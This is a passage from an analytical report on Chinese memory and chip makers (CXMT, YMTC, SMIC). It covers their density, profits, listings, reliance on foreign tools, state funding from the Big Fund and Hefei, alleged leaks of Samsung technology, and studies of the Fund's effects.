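| Cell area | 0.0044 µm² | 0.0025 µm² | 0.0020 µm² | 0.00123 µm² |
| Gigabits per mm² | 0.101 | 0.179 | 0.239 | 0.436 |
| Equivalent generation at Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron | D2y | D1x | D1z | D1b |

After D1z, the leading companies moved to D1a, D1b and D1c. SK Hynix finished verifying a phone memory chip on D1c in March 2026 (郑, 2026, *长鑫科技上半年营收大增873.6%，LPDDR6已向客户送样*). G4 is therefore three generations behind the newest process. Samsung's D1b stores 1.8 times as many bits per mm² as G4, so CXMT needs 1.8 times as much silicon for the same amount of memory. CXMT's density gains are also shrinking, from 77% between G1 and G3 to 34% between G3 and G4.

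CXMT has made visible progress on yield and speed in the past year. TrendForce's *CXMT DDR5 Reportedly Tops 9,000 MT/s on AMD Platform* (2026) cites a report that 90% of the company's current computer memory chips work, and describes the process used to make them as 17 nm-class. The 90% figure comes third-hand from a Chinese technology site, so it deserves some doubt. The speed in the headline is a memory maker's overclocking result, which shows what selected chips can do under favourable conditions.

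CXMT has also sent customers samples of LPDDR6, the newest standard for low-power memory, with a top speed of 12,800 megabits per second. 郑 notes that mass production in 2026 would put CXMT among the first companies to make it. CXMT trails Samsung on density because its cells are larger, but its memory can still meet the latest standard, which helps explain how it can compete in ordinary DRAM.

CXMT is further behind in HBM. *長鑫存儲季度利潤540億 上市後首份業績亮眼* (陳, 2026) reported on 30 October that CXMT planned to start mass-producing HBM3E within two months. The article puts current "capacity" at 20 to 30%, which may mean yield. Samsung and SK Hynix are expanding supplies of the next generation, HBM4.

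A good yield on single DRAM chips doesn't guarantee a good yield on HBM, which stacks DRAM dies, because one bad die can ruin the others. If each die had a 5% chance of failing during assembly, only 54% of twelve-die stacks would work. The dies also have to get thinner as more are stacked, from 56 micrometres in Samsung's eight-die HBM3 to 37 in the twelve-die version.

### From heavy losses to record profits

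CXMT lost 16.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 7.1 billion in 2024, then made 1.9 billion in 2025, according to prospectus figures reported in *Chipmaker CXMT Is Cleared for Chinese Mainland's Biggest IPO in Four Years* (Huang, 2026). Its profit in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded its combined losses for 2023 and 2024. *长鑫科技：2026年前三季度净利润1320.4亿元 同比扭亏为盈* (每日经济新闻, 2026) gives the results for the third quarter. *长存控股第一季度净利润超300亿元，研发费用率低于行业均值* (郑, 2026) gives YMTC's figures up to March 2026, taken from the prospectus of its parent company, CCSH. YMTC accounts for more than 90% of CCSH's revenue.

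| Billion yuan | CXMT revenue | CXMT net profit | YMTC's parent, revenue | YMTC's parent, net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | −16.3 | 18.7 | −19.2 |
| 2024 | about 24 | −7.1 | 45.2 | 6.8 |
| 2025 | 61.8 | 1.9 | 63.2 | 14.2 |
| First quarter 2026 | 50.8 | 24.8 | 47.0 | 33.4 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 99.5 | 52.8 | – | – |
| Third quarter 2026 | 118.7 | 54.4 | – | – |

In 2023, during a slump in memory prices, YMTC's parent made a loss larger than its revenue. About 11.4 billion yuan of the loss came from writing down unsold inventory. Its factories ran at 94% of capacity that year, so the problem was the chips' price and production cost.

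Market shares have risen along with profits. According to the research firm Counterpoint, YMTC had 14% of the world's NAND shipments by bits in the second quarter of 2026, ranking third behind Samsung and SK Hynix. Its share reached 16% in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：2026年第三季度长江存储NAND闪存比特出货量位居第三 市场份额为16%* (2026), though it ranked only fifth by revenue. YMTC sells mostly consumer products, while its rivals sell more of the expensive drives that data centres buy. CXMT took 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter, up from 5% a year earlier but down from 10% in the second quarter, according to Counterpoint data reported in 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026).

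CXMT listed in Shanghai on 27 July 2026. It had planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan but raised up to 66.6 billion, the largest offering in the Star Market's history. CXMT issued the shares at 8.66 yuan and they opened at 49.50, which made it the most valuable company on the mainland market (Liu, 2026, *CXMT surges 472% on debut*).

CXMT's August market value of nearly 4 trillion yuan calls for caution because trading in a small fraction of its shares set the price of the whole company. CXMT sold only about a tenth of its shares, and Chinese law bars earlier shareholders from selling for a year after a listing. The August value was about 18 times CXMT's annualized third-quarter profit and some 2,000 times its 2025 profit, so investors were betting that the boom would last.

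YMTC's listing is at an earlier stage. The Shanghai exchange accepted its parent's application on 21 August 2026, which opens the formal review. Baptista (2026) reports that the company wants to raise 33 billion yuan by selling 10 to 12% of its shares, which would value it at 275 to 330 billion yuan. Even the top of that range is only about ten times its first-quarter profit, so the planned price is a poor guide to what the market would pay.

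The prospectus may show that the Big Fund owns more of YMTC's parent than TrendForce reported. TrendForce's article on the listing gave the stake of the Fund's Phase II as 1.38%, but 华尔街见闻 gives it as 11.38% and names Phase II as one of four shareholders with more than 10%. If the higher number is right, as that list suggests, the Fund's two phases together own 23.35% of the parent, though Hubei Changsheng would still be the largest single owner.

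### How much of the profit comes from high prices

YMTC's average selling price in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.73 times its 2025 average. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 35.3% to 76.8%. Recalculating the quarter at 2025 prices, with costs unchanged, gives an estimate of the effect of price.

Author's estimate, treating all revenue as NAND:

- Revenue at 2025 prices: 47.0 ÷ 2.73 = 17.2 billion yuan
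- Cost of goods sold: 47.0 × (1 − 0.768) = 10.9 billion yuan
- Gross margin at 2025 prices: (17.2 − 10.9) ÷ 17.2 = about 37%

The result is within two percentage points of the actual margin for 2025. Higher prices therefore explain nearly all of the jump in YMTC's margin and about four fifths of its gross profit in the quarter. The estimate is rough, because a small part of the parent's revenue comes from other business and the mix of products may have changed. The 2025 margin was also probably higher than normal, since memory supply had begun to tighten in the third quarter of that year.

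Prices kept rising after March. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, finds that global NAND revenue in the third quarter rose around 400% year on year while the number of bits sold rose only 14%, so the average bit cost more than four times as much as a year earlier. The DRAM market grew by 369% over the same period, and Counterpoint's analyst described that growth as led by price too.

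CXMT is an even clearer case. Its gross margin reached 89.5% in the third quarter, even though its chips need far more silicon per bit than Samsung's. Industry sources cited by TrendForce say CXMT's prices average only 5 to 10% below its Korean rivals' and are higher than Samsung's in parts of the Chinese market. Customers pay such prices when they cannot get enough memory elsewhere.

High prices also make it hard to compare costs. YMTC's parent reported a NAND margin of 78.7% for the first quarter, close to SK Hynix's company-wide 79.3% and above Micron's 74.4%. If a rival could make the same flash for a fifth less than YMTC, its margin would be only about four percentage points higher at early 2026 prices, but nearly twelve points higher at 2025 prices. Similar margins in a boom are therefore weak evidence that YMTC could compete in a price war.

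Defenders of the two companies reasonably reply that only a firm with working factories could profit from the boom. YMTC's plants were running at 98% of capacity in early 2026. According to 东方财富网, its shipments grew about 50% in the year to the third quarter, more than three times as fast as the market. Higher prices can't explain that growth, because shipments are measured in bits. CXMT's third-quarter revenue was 7.1 times that of a year before, while the world DRAM market grew to 4.7 times its earlier size. Most of CXMT's growth came from the growth of the whole market, but its market share also rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level, ignoring exchange rates.

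*Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, credited new capacity, a faster increase in output and higher prices, and said that better yields and higher factory utilization reduced the cost of each chip. Cao has reason to stress the factors that management controls, but the gain in market share supports his account.

The companies also had to build those factories before anyone knew a boom was coming. Between the start of 2023 and March 2026, YMTC's parent spent 96.4 billion yuan on plant, equipment and other long-term assets. Its net profit over that period was about 35 billion yuan, nearly all of it from the final quarter. Without owners and lenders willing to fund expansion through the losses, YMTC would have had much less to sell when prices rose.

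CXMT may need such help less from now on. It took in 131 billion yuan of cash from its operations in the first half of 2026 (李, 2026, *长鑫科技上半年营收1503亿元，同比增873.6%，净利776亿大幅扭亏*). That is nearly half of the 283 billion yuan budgeted for its main production lines in Hefei and Beijing.

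## What the successes owe to imported machines, domestic tools and state money

Machines account for most of the cost of a new chip factory. If SMIC, YMTC and CXMT succeeded mainly by running imported machines well, their chips are weaker evidence of a self-sufficient Chinese industry than they seem. A city government, a customer or a foreign rival's engineers may also have contributed more to those chips than the Big Fund did.

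### What Naura and AMEC make

A factory builds a chip in layers and repeats the same few steps for each one.

| Step | What the machine does | Chinese makers | Foreign makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Lays a thin film on the wafer | Naura, Piotech | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Lithography | Projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating | SMEE | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
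| Etching | Cuts away the film wherever the coating no longer protects it | AMEC, Naura | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Inspection | Looks for defects and layers that do not line up | Skyverse | KLA |

AMEC, based in Shanghai, specialises in etching. Naura, in Beijing, has a wider range that also includes furnaces and cleaning equipment. Neither sells the lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

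The ban on EUV has made Naura's and AMEC's tools more important. SMIC works around the ban with multi-patterning, which adds rounds of deposition and etching. This shifts work from lithography, where China is weakest, to the steps where Naura and AMEC are strongest. YMTC's flash memory also relies mainly on deposition and etching.

YMTC worked especially closely with Naura to replace machines from Lam Research and Applied Materials, according to American Affairs' *The Evolution of China’s Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* (2024). The switch probably set YMTC back at first, since TechInsights linked the company's step down to 160 layers to immature Chinese tools.

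The domestic share of a Chinese chip factory's equipment depends on whether one counts types of machine or spending. Industry experts told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that all Chinese toolmakers together could not produce even 10% of the types of advanced machine that a 7 nm factory needs (*In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, 2023). That estimate is three years old, and the domestic share of spending could be quite different. But types are a good measure of dependence, because a factory with many Chinese etchers still cannot finish a wafer if it lacks one other essential machine.

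### How far SMIC relies on foreign machines

SMIC bought heavily from foreign suppliers before US restrictions tightened. When the US put the company on the Entity List in December 2020, officials said they would refuse only equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. Almost no machine met that description, since factories can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment between the 14 nm and 10 nm generations, according to industry sources who spoke to CSIS. Between November 2020 and April 2021, US officials approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion. A licence only permits a sale, so SMIC may have bought much less. From August 2021, officials refused nearly all applications to supply its most advanced factories.

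CSIS concluded that by then SMIC's main obstacle to making more complex 7 nm chips was lack of operating skill, not necessarily lack of equipment. The company had been developing N+2 since early 2020 with substantial help from foreign advisers, though none of them were American after October 2022. Making a phone processor with that equipment was an engineering achievement, but it was not the same as building a Chinese supply chain, which is what the Fund's founders wanted.

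The chipmakers still depend on foreign suppliers after delivery, because the imported machines need spare parts and servicing. American Affairs cites reports that trouble with foreign tools probably slowed production of Huawei's Ascend 910B processor in the summer of 2024.

CXMT has faced fewer US restrictions. The US left it off the Entity List in 2024, probably because the company had taken steps to comply with the controls and was an important customer for Japanese toolmakers. Baptista reports that a US government committee has since approved adding CXMT, though the US had not done so by July 2026. CXMT's rise is therefore poor evidence that Chinese tools can replace foreign ones.

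Design software is harder to judge. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei most likely designed the 2023 Kirin 9000s with pirated American software, since it had announced its own tools for 14 nm chips only months earlier. Ahmad and Wagner take Huawei's series of phone processors as clear proof that it had working tools of its own. But Huawei could have designed the same chips with pirated software, so their argument is weak for the Kirin 9000s. It is more persuasive for the later chips, because Huawei has had longer to develop its tools.

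### Chinese lithography

SMEE, China's leading lithography company, has been slow to develop an immersion machine, a DUV tool that prints finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer. American Affairs places SMEE considerably behind ASML, Nikon and Canon. A lithography company has to combine a light source, optics and an alignment system from different suppliers, so one weak component can hold back the whole machine.

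Huawei appears to lead the work on EUV. The main project copies ASML's approach, in which a laser heats material into a plasma that emits the light. Industry observers believed in late 2024 that a prototype was already being tested. On the most optimistic schedule, trial production would begin in 2026 and volume production in 2027, but American Affairs urged caution about all such dates. A second project would get its light from a particle accelerator and was unlikely to be usable before the end of the decade.

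The hopeful schedule now looks too optimistic. Ahmad and Wagner's June 2026 study of SMIC still lists the lack of EUV among China's handicaps. It also examines Huawei's published plan for denser chips, which relies on stacking until 2030. The jump in density planned for 2031 might involve some EUV, a third layer of circuits or more aggressive use of DUV, but Huawei does not seem to be counting on EUV machines before then.

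The Fund was late to address this problem. DIGITIMES reported only in June 2025 that the Fund planned to concentrate on weak points such as lithography and design software. Most of its money had gone to foundries, which must have spent much of it on foreign machines. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) describes a turn towards equipment, materials, advanced packaging and AI chips. One of the main deals put 450 million yuan, about 0.13% of Phase III's capital, into a Piotech spin-off that develops bonding machines for HBM.

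### Who paid for the years of losses

The Fund's admirers credit it with patience. A memory factory takes years to earn anything, and few private investors will accept such losses. A 2026 study by the Chinese credit-rating agency Dagong, *从长鑫科技看地方国资硬科技产业培育*, includes accounts that show how much outside money CXMT needed.

| Billion yuan | Cash from operations | Net cash spent on investment | Net cash from shareholders and lenders |
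|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −2.0 | 26.9 | 39.0 |
| 2023 | −7.3 | 44.0 | 50.8 |
| 2024 | 6.9 | 72.4 | 77.2 |
| 2025 | 36.5 | 86.8 | 46.1 |

From 2022 to 2024, CXMT's operations consumed 2.3 billion yuan in total, while it invested 143 billion and raised 167 billion.

Phase II of the Fund and Hefei's state investors supplied some of that money by investing in Xinqiao, a CXMT subsidiary whose registered capital rose from 5 billion yuan in February 2022 to 52.1 billion in August 2024. Even if they had paid for the whole increase, their contribution would be only about 28% of what CXMT raised over the three years. Lenders supplied much of the rest, and CXMT's liabilities doubled from 83.5 billion yuan at the end of 2022 to 167.3 billion two years later.

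Hefei took a bigger risk on CXMT than the Big Fund did, and took it earlier. The first stage of the project began in 2016 and cost 18 billion yuan, of which a city investment company paid 14.4 billion. That was about 23% of the city's budget revenue that year. The Big Fund's Phase II invested in December 2020, in a 15.65 billion yuan funding round that also included a fund linked to the phone maker Xiaomi. CXMT had started production the year before, so Hefei had already carried the risk that the technology would not work at all.

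The Fund can claim more credit for YMTC, where Phase I was a founding investor alongside Hubei's state funds. It was also an early backer of the toolmakers. *China's Big Fund Plans USD421 Million Sell-Off in Chip Firms* (Wei, 2025) describes nearly a decade of support for Naura. Phase I also invested in Piotech before its listing and was still its largest shareholder in September 2025.

Insurers' stakes in CXMT slightly weaken the claim that only the state would take the risk. 冯, writing for Huanqiu in May 2026, reports that six insurance investors held 2.385 billion yuan of registered capital in CXMT's predecessor after a share transfer in March 2023, during its worst year. But several of the six belong to state-owned groups, and in a share transfer the money usually goes to the previous owner, not the company. Private investors did join, including the property developer Country Garden.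 When Country Garden, by then troubled, needed to sell its CXMT shares in December 2024, a Hefei state fund covered the loss by buying them at the original price.

Some Chinese commentators also doubted that the Fund was patient enough. Caixin's *How to Better Mobilize Private Investment in the Chip Sector* (2024) urged Phase III to invest earlier, hold for longer and accept more risk, which implies that the first two phases did less of this than their admirers say. A likely reason is that the Fund's own investors want returns while chipmakers struggle to make a profit, as Caixin's *China’s Big Fund III Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024) notes.

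Other patient capital is now appearing on a small scale. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) reports that CXMT, AMEC, an Alibaba affiliate and other investors set up a 3.91 billion yuan fund for long-term technology research. Shanghai state capital holds 20% of it. The fund is about 1% the size of Phase III.

### Know-how from Samsung and other foreign companies

To develop its first memory chips, CXMT bought technical documents from the bankrupt German memory maker Qimonda, licensed patents from Infineon, and hired experienced engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron, SanDisk and TSMC. Dagong describes this as a lawful shortcut past basic research.

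Korean prosecutors say part of CXMT's progress came from stolen technology. 유 (2026) reports in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”* that Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process, which cost 1.6 trillion won to develop, reached CXMT in 2016. A former Samsung engineer surnamed Jeon, who had spent almost three decades at the company, described in court how the leaked technology let CXMT skip years of research, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026).

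At an appeal hearing, a convicted former Samsung manager admitted wrongdoing for the first time and said that the process CXMT used was Samsung's (채, 2026, *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*). A defendant who hopes for a shorter sentence has a reason to be contrite, so the admission is weaker evidence than documents would be. The cases are still going on. On 3 December 2026, prosecutors asked a Seoul court to sentence two more former Samsung employees who had moved to CXMT to ten and seven years in prison (진, 2026, *'삼성 D램 기술 CXMT 유출 혐의' 2명, 징역 10년·7년 구형*).

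Not every Korean leak case bears on these companies. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) covers a man who passed on camera-sensor technology, which has little to do with memory chips, while looking for work, including at Huawei's chip-design arm.

If the Korean account is right, the leak explains much of CXMT's early speed but less of its later progress. In the TechInsights comparison, Samsung's 18 nm generation corresponds to CXMT's G3. The newer G4 is denser, so CXMT either learned to improve the process or obtained further help. CXMT also needed investors' money to build factories. Samsung's development cost comes to roughly 8 billion yuan, about a twentieth of what CXMT raised between 2022 and 2024, although the leak was worth more than that because it also saved CXMT years of work.

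### Huawei, the export controls and government orders

In March 2023 the Chinese government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC, AMEC and Naura at the centre of a new drive for self-reliance, with Huawei effectively in charge. According to American Affairs, the industry ministry had wanted the Big Fund to set the industry's priorities, but the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, preferred Huawei and won. One observer said the agency had "basically given Huawei a blank check".

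These accounts rely on unnamed insiders, but if they are correct, Chinese planners themselves lost confidence in the Fund as the industry's coordinator. Huawei could do more than a financial investor. It recruited equipment engineers, invested along the supply chain and apparently set up an experimental factory with SMEE and a Shanghai research centre. The 2023 decision cannot explain how SMIC began N+2 three years earlier, but Huawei had lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020 and badly needed a Chinese factory that could make its chips.

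Export controls similarly helped the toolmakers by giving Chinese factories a reason to buy domestic machines that they would otherwise have avoided. By May 2021, according to a Nikkei Asia report that CSIS cites, YMTC had kept more than 800 people working full-time for two years on replacing American suppliers. That effort therefore began around the time the US blacklisted Huawei in 2019, about three years after the Fund invested in YMTC. Fear of sanctions seems to have changed YMTC's purchasing more than its shareholders had. American toolmakers also complained that the controls had given Chinese innovation a massive boost. They had an interest in saying this because they wanted looser rules, but YMTC's behaviour supports their claim.

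The government also gives orders, such as verbally telling data-centre companies to put Chinese AI processors first. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to HLMC, part of the rival Hua Hong group, "at the government's direction rather than by choice", but they do not say how they know this. If true, it is some of the clearest evidence of state influence beyond money, since no shareholder with 8% of SMIC could make it hand its best processes to a competitor. Licensing makes sanctions on SMIC alone less effective, but it could also discourage SMIC from developing the next process if it expects to have to share that too.

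### Studies of funded and unfunded firms

With so many causes at work, the natural test is to compare companies that received the Fund's money with similar ones that did not. Mei, Wu and Yang (2024), in *国家产业投资基金的创新激励效应研究*, did this for chip companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2009 and 2021. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (funded firms after − funded firms before) − (unfunded firms after − unfunded firms before)

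The subtraction removes changes that affected the whole industry. The version they used allows for companies receiving money in different years.

They found that the Fund significantly increased innovation, mainly the more substantial kind. Funded companies found it easier to borrow for longer periods, got more credit from suppliers and attracted more attention from investors. The Fund also restrained these companies' managers from making short-term and self-serving decisions. This is the best published support for the Fund, although the last finding is awkward given what investigators later alleged about the Fund's own managers.

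The study is limited evidence about the successes because its sample excludes YMTC and CXMT, which had not listed by 2021, and companies that failed before they could list. It also assumes that funded and unfunded firms would have followed similar paths without the money. If the Fund's managers were good at spotting companies about to improve, the result partly reflects their choice of companies rather than the effect of the money.

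Research on other Chinese industrial policies is less encouraging. *Impacts of industrial guidance funds on the performance of Chinese manufacturing enterprises* (Kajitani, Chen and Mitsunami, 2023) matched each manufacturer backed by a guidance fund with similar unfunded ones. Guidance funds are public-private investment funds, and the Big Fund is one of them. Funded firms increased their fixed assets by about 50 percentage points and their employment by 20 points relative to average growth. Their sales and research intensity did not change significantly, and their productivity may have fallen. The study had at most 126 firms after matching and followed them for only two years, which is too short to judge a memory factory.

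A summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, describes a similar result for Made in China 2025, the government's plan for advanced manufacturing. Subsidies and research spending rose, with few clear gains in patents or productivity. State money reliably makes Chinese companies spend more, but whether they also achieve more is much less certain. The only one of these studies to look at the Big Fund itself is also the only one with a clearly positive result. The Fund may therefore be better than most such programmes, though a single study of listed companies is weak evidence for that.

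### What a fair count would need

SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Naura and AMEC are well known because they succeeded, so they make the Fund look better than it is, while the 2022 arrests make it look worse. CXMT likewise gives too favourable a picture of Hefei's investments, since the city lost money on plasma displays, solar panels and a biotechnology project before CXMT paid off.

A fair count has to include every investment. According to an analysis cited by TrendForce, Phase I invested in 23 companies and 75 projects, so the famous names are at most a fifth of its companies. *Inside China's Largest Semiconductor Investment Fund*, by Sayari, a company that sells ownership data, puts the Fund's holdings at more than 3,000 companies, presumably including firms the Fund owns indirectly. Many of these companies will be neither triumphs nor scandals. One is the chip designer Anlogic, whose shares the Fund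 has been selling. Anlogic expected to lose 230 to 280 million yuan in 2025, according to *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026), a summary of Caixin's reporting.

The cost of these successes includes more than the Fund's own capital. Hefei's equity, cheap loans, tax breaks and land all helped the same companies, and a return calculated on the Fund's stake alone omits the cost of that help.

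The Fund's returns should become easier to measure as it sells its stakes. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) reports a series of sales as the earlier phases reach their planned exit, but the figures so far are incomplete. The two sales that Wei describes, of shares in Piotech and Yandong Microelectronics, would bring in just over 3 billion yuan, or about 2% of what Phase I invested. Calculating the return on a sale also requires the purchase price and date. If a fund could have earned 8% a year elsewhere, it would need to more than double its money over ten years to match that.

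The nearest published estimate of returns covers government-led industrial funds in general. Kajitani and his co-authors cite data showing that by March 2018 these funds' average return on investments they had sold was less than a third of private equity's. The Big Fund has probably done better since, because Phase I was still investing then and the memory boom came much later.

Finding a comparison group is the hardest part, because the government uses several policies at once. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (2026) solves this problem by using a 2014 change to China's budget law, which limited the subsidies that cities could pay and pushed them towards venture investing. The change affected some cities more than others for reasons unrelated to any one company's prospects, so researchers can compare them. A study of the Big Fund would need a similar event. The 2022 investigations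 might be one, if they delayed some investments that the Fund had already approved while others went through.
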